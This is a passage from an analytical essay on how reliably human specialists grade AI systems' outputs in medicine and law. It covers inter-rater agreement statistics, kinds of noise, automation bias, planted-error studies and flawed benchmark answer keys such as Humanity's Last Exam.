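Specialists in traditional Chinese medicine also seem to agree closely, though averaging accounts for part of this. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, took 60 real outpatient cases and collected reports on them from 16 language models and 60 practising physicians. Five senior specialists, who did not know who had written what, scored each report on nine dimensions. Reliability ranged from 0.748 to 0.940, but these figures describe the average of five people's scores. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives an estimate for one grader:

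reliability of one grader = R / (*k* − (*k* − 1)R)

Here R is the reliability of the average and *k* is the number of graders. The top figure becomes 0.940 / (5 − 4 × 0.940) = 0.76, and the bottom one becomes 0.37. The table shows the same calculation done separately for the models' reports and the physicians' reports.

| What the specialists scored | Models' reports: five graders | Models' reports: one grader | Physicians' reports: five graders | Physicians' reports: one grader |
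|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.957 | 0.82 | 0.824 | 0.48 |
| Treatment principle | 0.922 | 0.70 | 0.712 | 0.33 |
| Prescription | 0.903 | 0.65 | 0.668 | 0.29 |
| Dosage | 0.901 | 0.65 | 0.897 | 0.64 |
| How to take the medicine | 0.645 | 0.27 | 0.643 | 0.26 |

The specialists probably agreed more about the models because the models' work varied more in quality. One model, BianCang, diagnosed "Feiwei disease" in 42 of its 60 patients, including a woman with metastatic breast cancer. Specialists who would disagree about two competent prescriptions can easily agree that this is wrong. A developer can therefore raise the reported reliability by including a few terrible systems, even though the graders are no better at telling good systems apart.

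Two studies of legal text show how far results can differ within one field. In *GREEKBARBENCH*, Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) had two licensed lawyers score language models' answers to 87 questions from the Greek bar exams. The lawyers gave each answer a score from 1 to 10 for its handling of the facts, its citations and its analysis. Their agreement, measured by alpha, averaged 0.74. They had a reference answer for every question, so they could check much of the work against it. For example, one question asks who is liable when a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient with acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the reference answer names both the dermatologist and the assistant, along with the two relevant articles of the Civil Code.

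In Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues' *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five law students in Quebec read 297 passages from insurance forms beside versions simplified by GPT-4 Turbo, and scored how well each version preserved the legal meaning. Changing a single word could alter what a policy covers, because in Quebec law a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile". The students gave identical scores only 26% of the time, and alpha, a measure of their agreement, was only 0.10.

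Some of this disagreement came from the scoring method. The students first chose a bracket (7–10 for "accurate", 2–6 for "seems imprecise", 1 for "off-track") and then subtracted a point from the top of the bracket for each error. Two students who found the same single error could give it a 9 and a 5. Three of the five students tended to be lenient and two strict. None saw the rest of the contract. Beauchemin and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as a problem, because lawyers interpret texts differently. That may be true of practising lawyers, but this study can't separate differences of legal opinion from the effects of inexperience, missing context and an awkward scale.

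### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues were fully qualified, and the researchers prepared them carefully, but they still agreed poorly on grades. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of the messages.

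Before grading, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the rubric, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then independently graded all 360 responses on eight factors, using five-point scales with a written description for every point. They did not know which model had written which response.

| Factor | ICC, one grader | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
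| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |

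A common guideline calls an ICC below 0.40 poor, and every single-grader figure falls well short of it.

Agreement was worst on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system, largely because of psychiatrist C. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses and averaged 2.13, while psychiatrist A spread grades across 3, 4 and 5 and averaged 3.82.

A steady gap in strictness can make alpha negative, so the negative value doesn't have to mean, as Jafari and colleagues interpret it, that when one psychiatrist graded high, the others graded low. If A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, their grades for the same response would always differ, while two grades drawn at random from the whole set would differ only about half the time. Alpha would then be close to −1, even though A and C never ranked two responses in opposite orders. The researchers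 also point out that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so this adds little support for their interpretation.

Interviews after the grading showed that the gap came from different standards. C gave a high grade for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. C's reason was that a chatbot has no way of determining how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

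The three also had different priorities. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and tended to pass responses that contained nothing harmful. B worried about responses so cold that the user would close the chat and not try again. C asked whether advice that suited one cultural community might be wrong for another. Overall, A's grades averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement would not remove the disagreement. For boundaries, though, the rubric seems to have combined two questions, whether a response contains the words "I am an AI" and how much it should lose for leaving them out. All three psychiatrists could surely agree on the first, but they disagree on the second. With a yes-or-no criterion for the reminder, they would probably have agreed on whether it was there, and the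 points they gave it would have shown their disagreement about its importance.

Some of the eight grades may also have measured the same thing. Grades for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists apparently based both on their judgment of overall risk. B's grades for empathy and boundaries were also strongly correlated (0.901), while C's were almost uncorrelated (0.051).

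The harm grades are also hard to interpret because Jafari and colleagues first describe every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but later say that higher harm scores mean more harm. C's harm grades averaged above 4.7. If higher scores mean more harm, C thought almost every response was dangerous, which fits the researchers' account of C as consistently strict. If 5 is best, C thought almost all the responses were safe and objected mainly to the missing disclaimers. This second interpretation seems more likely, since it is hard to believe that a psychiatrist would give nearly the maximum harm rating to typical answers from GPT-5 and Claude.

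Disagreement was greatest on psychosis and suicide. The researchers measured it as the average distance between each of the three grades and their mean. Grades of 4, 4 and 5 give a distance of 0.44, and grades of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. This distance averaged 0.602 for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for those that might support suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 for those that might punish behaviour linked to ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale. Still, the specialists agreed less on suicide, where developers most need reliable grades because a bad answer could kill someone.

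The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some models than others. The distance on boundaries was 0.921 for GPT-5 and 0.758 for Grok-4. A developer therefore can't assume that a panel will be as reliable on one system as on another.

Only one of the three graders held each philosophy, so nobody can tell from this study whether culturally minded psychiatrists grade boundaries strictly or whether only C does. All three trained in the United States, and they explained their reasoning after grading, when people can make their habits sound more principled than they were. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask for replication. The result shows that careful preparation doesn't guarantee agreement, but not how often psychiatrists would disagree this badly.

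### Three kinds of noise

Psychiatrist C's strictness is an example of what Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call *level noise* in their book *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" for unwanted variation in professional judgments, and they distinguish three kinds:

- *Level noise* is a difference in overall strictness. One physician passes 90% of chatbot answers and another passes 70%.
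- *Pattern noise* is a difference in how people react to particular cases. Two physicians pass the same share of answers but fail different ones, perhaps because one has treated a warfarin patient for a serious bleed and the other cares most about tone.
- *Occasion noise* is variation within one person. A physician fails the warfarin answer on Monday morning and would have passed it late on Friday.

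Each kind of noise needs a different remedy. Level noise does little damage if every grader grades every system, because a strict grader lowers all the scores equally. Organisers can also subtract each grader's average from that grader's scores. Subtracting the average wouldn't have made C's grades for boundaries useful, because 332 identical grades contain almost no information about which responses were better. Pattern noise calls for more graders, since one person's blind spot stays the same however often that person grades. Occasion noise shrinks if the same person grades the responses again on another day.

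Researchers can separate pattern noise from occasion noise only by giving people the same item twice. Neither the psychiatrists nor HealthBench's physicians graded anything twice. Evidence from medicine suggests that occasion noise could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, and reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If a physician's own verdicts vary that much, some of the disagreement between physicians does not come from their differing philosophies.

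### What HealthBench's physicians disagreed about

Finding the usual reasons for disagreement takes a much larger group than three psychiatrists. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for HealthBench. Each physician read a conversation and a model's response, and marked whether the response met one of the benchmark's 34 consensus criteria. Each combination of conversation, response and criterion counts as one case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had two graders.

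The researchers used a statistical model to divide up the variation in the verdicts:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the leniency figure as level noise and the remainder as pattern and occasion noise, and conclude that physicians' disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case.

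Level noise, the variation in how strict graders are overall, seems to be low. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Yes-or-no criteria may be one reason, because they leave graders less room to differ in strictness than a numerical scale does.

The remainder includes more than real disagreement, because the formula has no term for the case itself. Suppose a criterion requires a warning about bleeding, and two physicians both mark it as met for a response that gives the warning and not met for one that leaves it out. The physicians agree completely, but the formula puts the difference between the two verdicts in the remainder because neither their leniency nor the criterion can explain it.

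Borgohain and Mariathas don't estimate how much of the remainder consists of such differences, but a rough calculation from their figures is possible. Two physicians who graded the same case disagreed about 22.0% of the time, and physicians passed 77% of the cases overall. If they had handed out passes at random at that rate, they would have disagreed 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time. So:

chance-corrected agreement = 1 − 0.220/0.354 = 0.38

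About 38% of the variation in verdicts is therefore shared between two physicians judging the same case. The criteria account for about 16 of those 38 percentage points, which leaves about 22 for real differences between responses. Those 22 points fall within the 81.8% supposed to be noise, so roughly a quarter of that 81.8% probably comes from physicians correctly noticing that some responses are better than others.

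This weakens the researchers' interpretation of the 81.8% figure but does not overturn their main conclusion. About 62% of the variation is still disagreement, and differences in leniency explain very little of it. A reliability of 0.38 is also low for a single verdict.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that predict which cases physicians dispute, but most of their attempts failed. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a reliable difference. Criteria that called for a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement, but the wording of criteria and the length of responses together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. A program that used the full text of each case to predict disagreement did no better than chance.

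One feature did matter. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of HealthBench's conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a dispute are 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 for missing context and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 for no uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.55.

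Physicians did not disagree more when medicine had no clear answer. They can agree that the evidence is mixed, and then agree on whether a response admitted it. Missing information is harder to handle because each physician has to supply it. If a woman asks whether an antibiotic is safe and doesn't mention her other medicines, one physician may picture a healthy 30-year-old and another a 75-year-old on warfarin. One of the psychiatrists described the same difficulty: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

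This is encouraging because benchmark designers can add a patient's age and medicines to a question, but can't resolve open questions in medicine. However, the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison doesn't show that missing context caused the disagreement. Conversations with missing context may be graded on different criteria, such as whether the response asked for more information. Physicians disagreed more about those criteria (30.0%) than about criteria on expressing uncertainty (19.2%). A direct test would be to add the missing details to the disputed conversations and have physicians grade them again.

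### Sixteen law professors choose between answers

The psychiatrists disagreed about how high a standard to set, but specialists can choose the better of two answers without agreeing on that. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) tested such comparisons on contract law in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. They argue that professors share a professional standard even for questions with no single right answer.

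The researchers invited all 60 professors who had recently taught from a particular casebook, and 16 took part. The professors submitted questions that students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. These covered the facts or holdings of cases, explanations of doctrines, applications of the law to hypothetical situations, and the policies behind rules. One question was why courts disfavour punitive damages in contract law. Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues.

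Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same 40 questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. They had to choose the one they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. They made 2,918 comparisons, most of them between a professor's answer and an AI system's.

The 16 judges preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time, and the lowest rate for any judge was 56%. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers. For individual professors, the share of answers flagged as harmful ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

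To keep length from deciding the result, the researchers told the AI systems to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, based on sample answers that the professors had written earlier. Even so, length was the strongest predictor of which answer won. Raising an answer's length by one standard deviation relative to its rival nearly doubled its odds of winning. AI answers also won more often than length and six other features of style predicted, so length doesn't fully explain the preference for them. But the features were crude counts of things like question marks and legal references, and smoother prose could explain some of the remaining preference.

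There is stronger evidence that specialists share a preference than that they share a standard. When two or more professors judged the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on the other two kinds. For comparison, GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. Salinas and colleagues compare the professors' rates with a "minimum", which they describe as the agreement expected if the professors had nothing in common except a liking for AI answers. For each pair of answers, they calculate it as |1 − 2*p*|, where *p* is the share of judges who chose the AI.

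The observed rate can't fall below this minimum. If three judges split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the observed agreement is 1/3. The minimum is also |1 − 2 × 2/3| = 1/3. Agreement above the minimum is therefore weak evidence of shared standards.

A better comparison is with judges who decide at random but choose the AI answer 75.9% of the time, which is Gemini's win rate. Two such judges would agree on about 63% of pairs (0.759² + 0.241²), barely less than the professors' 65% and 68%. After correction for chance, the professors' agreement is about 0.37 on policy questions and roughly 0.1 or less on the others.

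Other evidence also suggests a common standard. The professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over an AI answer if other judges also thought well of that colleague. Their liking for AI answers may also reflect a shared view of what a good answer is, but a shared taste for a certain way of writing could produce the same agreement rates.

The result is also weaker evidence of professors' abilities than the paper's title suggests. The researchers told the professors to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research if they could, as though a line of students were waiting. They gave Gemini a similar instruction to be brief and direct, but a language model can write 90 words in less than three minutes. The comparison is therefore fair only for a busy professor who has little time to think after class. Professors from the 14 top-ranked law schools were also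 over-represented, making up 38% of participants but 22% of those invited.

Nobody checked the answers against the law or measured whether students learned more from the preferred ones. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* that "we're not advocating for wholesale adoption of AI tutors".

### Settle the disagreement or keep it?

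When specialists disagree, organisers usually average the grades or take a vote. If A gives a response 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, a grade that neither psychiatrist would defend. A chatbot trained on such averages might learn to mention its limits vaguely. That would satisfy C no better than saying nothing, and it could irritate B's patients. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is therefore a policy choice, although it looks like a neutral calculation.

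One alternative is to settle the disagreement through clearer guidelines, more training or *adjudication*, in which graders discuss a disputed item until they reach a verdict. This makes sense if someone has made a mistake, such as missing the warfarin interaction. The HealthBench results suggest that supplying missing facts might settle some other disputes, and the Greek lawyers' fairly high agreement suggests that reference answers help.

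Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists, and they give three reasons. The psychiatrists had already had a calibration session, and a longer one might have produced conformity instead of independent judgment. Their disagreement came from their clinical philosophies, so one of them would have had to give up a defensible position. And adjudication requires a correct answer, but one psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response."

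The first reason is the weakest. Ninety minutes is a short time to discuss eight scales, and the researchers never asked the psychiatrists to talk through their disputed grades. If they had, C's rule about disclaimers would probably have come up within minutes, and the organisers could have rewritten the criterion. The psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot should interrupt a distressed person to say that it is a machine, and the second and third reasons are more persuasive for that dispute. Discussion might have produced a single grade without settling it.

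A panel's verdict can also depend on who sits on it. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel of human experts rescored 30 hospital cases. Their scores matched the first panel's less closely than those of a group of language models did. The comparison is uneven because the models scored many more of the first panel's cases than the second panel did, but it is still a reason not to treat one panel's consensus as the truth.

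The other option is to treat the disagreement as information. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking specialists to state their clinical approach before they grade, and publishing the grades separately for each approach. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to grades from psychiatrists whose priorities suit its callers. A developer could also have a chatbot respond more cautiously, or pass the conversation to a person, on subjects on which specialists disagree.

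This also has drawbacks. A developer has to release one chatbot, and three sets of grades don't determine how it should behave. It's hard for a general-purpose chatbot to match an approach to a user, because it's often unclear whether the user is curious or in crisis. Preserving every disagreement would also preserve plain mistakes. The physician who overlooked the warfarin interaction made an error, so her verdict isn't a legitimate minority view.

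Organisers should find out what kind of disagreement they have before deciding how to handle it. Once they have the independent grades, they can ask the graders who differ to explain their reasoning. If a reference book, a clearer criterion or another fact about the patient would change someone's mind, the organisers should settle the dispute. If the graders understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the organisers should keep both grades and leave the choice to someone who is accountable for the product. Jafari and colleagues add that patients and carers have a claim to be heard alongside psychiatrists, since they may have their own views on how a chatbot should behave.

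Developers don't need to settle every disagreement between specialists. If psychiatrists A, B and C all grade one chatbot higher than another, a developer can choose that chatbot without deciding how strict a psychiatrist should be. But if they rank the chatbots differently, averaging their grades hides a choice between their priorities, and the developer should make that choice openly.

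## Do specialists catch the errors that matter?

Specialists can agree with each other and still be wrong, so agreement doesn't show how many dangerous answers they miss. Researchers can measure this by planting mistakes in otherwise good outputs and counting how many the specialists find, or by having other experts check the specialists' work afterwards.

### Four mistakes in eighteen messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in replies to patients. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

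- a typo in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that blamed a stomach bug when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed about two-thirds of the errors. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. One physician corrected all four drafts.

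The typo and the vaccine advice were visible in the draft. To catch the other two errors, physicians had to think of a diagnosis that the draft left out. Omissions should be harder to spot, but most physicians missed the visible errors too.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% left each error in, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still missed the mistake. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few AI drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. These clinicians were more cautious than the physicians in the simulation, but editing a draft doesn't necessarily mean checking it for errors.

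After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. That's plausible, but testing it would require a second group that saw more errors. The experiment also had no group writing replies from scratch, so nobody knows how many of these physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft.

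### Following bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own knowledge should contradict it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of how large the bias is in medicine.

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had simulated but presented as the output of a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

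| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Beginners did almost as well as veterans when the suggestion was right, and their difference in skill appeared only when it was wrong. An organiser who tests graders on mostly good outputs could therefore hire weak ones without noticing.

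Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the usual reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

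| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted 14-point gap in top diagnoses comes entirely from the other three cases, where it would be about 29 points. The physicians given faulty advice would then have diagnosed about 62% of those cases correctly. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

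Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but their comparison doesn't isolate it. The control group had good advice, which presumably raised its scores, so physicians who ignored a faulty recommendation and worked alone would also have scored lower than the control group. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from losing help. The mammogram figures have the same limitation, but a fall from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists is hard to explain unless many of them followed the wrong suggestion.

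*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, however, reports a trial in real practice in which specialists saw patients whom a chatbot had already assessed. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had no chatbot assessment, and it did little better than chance. They regard this as compelling evidence that the specialists weren't simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. The result is reassuring about ordinary consultations, but if the chatbot and the specialists usually reach the same conclusions, the two groups' notes would look alike whether or not anyone copied. Only the cases where the chatbot was wrong could show whether specialists were copying it.

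### Lawyers and invented citations

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in AI-written legal work and counted how many practising lawyers find. The closest evidence is a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, described in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The researchers had 127 law students complete legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. Students who used Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before answering, had about as many *hallucinations* (invented facts or sources) in their work as students who worked without AI. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no such search, improved the students' analysis but introduced hallucinations into their work.

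The errors arose naturally, so the trial can't separate how often o1-preview produced fabrications from how often the students caught them. It does show that the students missed some fabrications. Practising lawyers might do better, since they have more experience and can lose their licence.

Some lawyers don't check AI output. Courts keep finding citations to cases that don't exist, and LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* notes that the lawyers responsible come from firms of every size, including Sullivan & Cromwell. But over 60% of the American incidents involve people representing themselves. Court records also include only the fabrications somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound, so the records can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

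The physicians read the mistake in Biro and colleagues' drafts and didn't recognise it, whereas a lawyer who files an invented case has probably never looked it up, and would have discovered the problem in a minute if she had. A real case that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because the lawyer has to read the judgment. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that people without lawyers, and AI tools that check citations, often can't access the official reports of cases, and it urges courts to make them free.

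### Grading compared with reviewing

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were clearing an inbox, and those in Qazi and colleagues' study had about twelve minutes to diagnose each patient. None of them was working as a grader. A grader's only task is to find errors, and she can usually take her time because no patient is waiting. If she has a rubric that lists drug interactions, she doesn't need to remember to look for them. A careful grader should therefore miss fewer than two-thirds of serious errors.

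However, some causes of the misses also apply to graders. A grader reads a fluent answer before forming her own opinion. She may read thousands of responses, and if the system is good, most of them will be fine. She also bears less responsibility than a doctor who signs a message to her own patient, which could make her less careful.

Organisers can measure the miss rate directly by slipping answers with known errors into the batch. Suppose they plant 50 dangerous answers and the graders catch 35. The graders miss 30%, give or take about 13 percentage points because 50 is a small sample. The organisers can then correct the headline figure:

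true error rate ≈ share of answers flagged / share of planted errors caught

If the graders catch 70% of the planted errors, flag 7% of the other answers, and rarely raise false alarms, the true error rate in those other answers is about 0.07/0.70, or 10%. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure.

Correcting for missed errors can make a large difference for systems that look very safe. If the physicians who tested ChatGPT for Clinicians missed two-thirds of the errors, as the physicians in the inbox study did, there were about 84 unsatisfactory responses instead of the 28 or so they found. They may well have caught nearly all of the errors, but we can't tell from the published safety figure.

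### Errors in the answer key

Specialists also make mistakes when they write answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, contributed by nearly 1,000 specialists. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used its own search agent and independent experts to audit HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

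One disputed question was how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer in the key was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant American standard as allowing an hour only for vials, which would mean an ampoule must be used immediately.

The benchmark's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026), replied in their Nature paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They say the second figure would rise to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer but that others had missed. They add that some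 questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search won't find, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option.

These are fair points, and an answer that a published paper contradicts isn't necessarily wrong. But the makers let question writers defend their own answers, which they had a reason to do, and even 15.4% is roughly one question in six.

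Some of the errors come from how the benchmark's makers chose questions. They offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong key passes that test easily, since a model that answers correctly appears to fail. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If only 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and nearly all of those got through, they would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. This is only an illustration, because some attempts were revisions of the same question, but it shows how a filter can turn a low error rate among specialists into a high one in the benchmark. The makers also didn't expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* says that experts spent only a few minutes per question.

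In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole benchmark. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Some revisions fixed only the worked solution or the notation. One chemistry question used wrong molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy it.

On the text-only questions, the scores of seven models rose by about nine percentage points on average. Where the researchers had changed the question or the answer, the average gain was about 34 points. The ranking of the models stayed the same, although some gaps narrowed. A flawed answer key may therefore distort estimates of a model's ability more than it distorts comparisons between models.

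Part of the rise could be circular. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, used several language models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but a model's answer may have influenced them, just as a suggested rating influenced the radiologists.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions in its own fields. HLE-Diamond, a later refinement by HLE's makers, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists it as part of the company's index of model ability. Cleaner questions matter more as models improve. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer scores about 85%, and a model that scores 95% has probably learned some of the mistakes.

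### What sways graders besides correctness

Of the influences on specialists' preferences, length has the best evidence, since both the lawyers who compared memos and the law professors tended to prefer longer texts. The review of patient messaging found that AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so a preference for longer text will tend to favour AI in comparisons with professionals. Artificial Analysis adjusts HealthBench scores for length, which removes a reward for padding but may also penalise an answer that is long because the patient's problem is complicated.

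Graders can more easily separate polish from accuracy if they score each separately. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 healthcare professionals rated ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. GPT-3.5's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but not for accuracy or relevance. The professionals apparently didn't let a pleasant style raise their grades for accuracy, although 20 replies are too few to rule out a small effect. In AA-Briefcase, one of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, language models also judge the quality of the analysis and the presentation in separate comparisons. The same method would suit human experts.

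There is less evidence about confidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. On HLE, a model's stated confidence would be a poor guide to its accuracy. When HLE's creators asked models how sure they were, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence typically missed its real accuracy by 89 percentage points. Errors in the answer key exaggerate such figures, because some confident, correct answers are marked wrong. On the items that Zhai and colleagues corrected, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, which still leaves a wide gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

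Knowing the source can raise or lower a grade, and hiding it doesn't always work, because graders may guess it. Kaur and colleagues' participants recognised 73% of GPT's replies but also mistook half of the doctors' replies for GPT's. That gives a *d′* of about 0.6, slightly better than guessing. A grader who is sure a chatbot wrote a reply may therefore be marking down a doctor's work. To measure the effect of the label, researchers could show the same answer to two groups of graders, labelled "AI" for one and "physician" for the other.

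### When the system is better than the grader

All this assumes that the specialist would recognise the right answer, which becomes less certain as AI systems improve. For its 2025 HealthBench paper, OpenAI asked physicians to improve on models' answers. They succeeded with answers from September 2024 models but not with those from April 2025 models. The scoring rubric rewards thoroughness, so the result doesn't prove that physicians had nothing to add. A physician who can't improve the average answer might also still catch the occasional dangerous one.

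*Building Medical Superintelligence* describes an October 2026 study in which Microsoft AI compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system diagnosed 83% correctly, while physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

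One of these physicians might grade the system on the hard cases by comparing its diagnoses with her own, which would be wrong 64% of the time. If her mistakes were unrelated to the system's, she would mark 64% of its correct diagnoses as wrong. Over 100 cases, she would reject about 53 correct diagnoses and about 17 incorrect ones, so her grades would be a poor guide to the system's errors.

A sensible grader would instead read the system's diagnosis, ask whether it explained the symptoms, and look up what she didn't know. A specialist in the relevant disease would also do better than a generalist. How much this helps depends on whether checking an answer is easier than producing one.

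### Is checking easier than producing?

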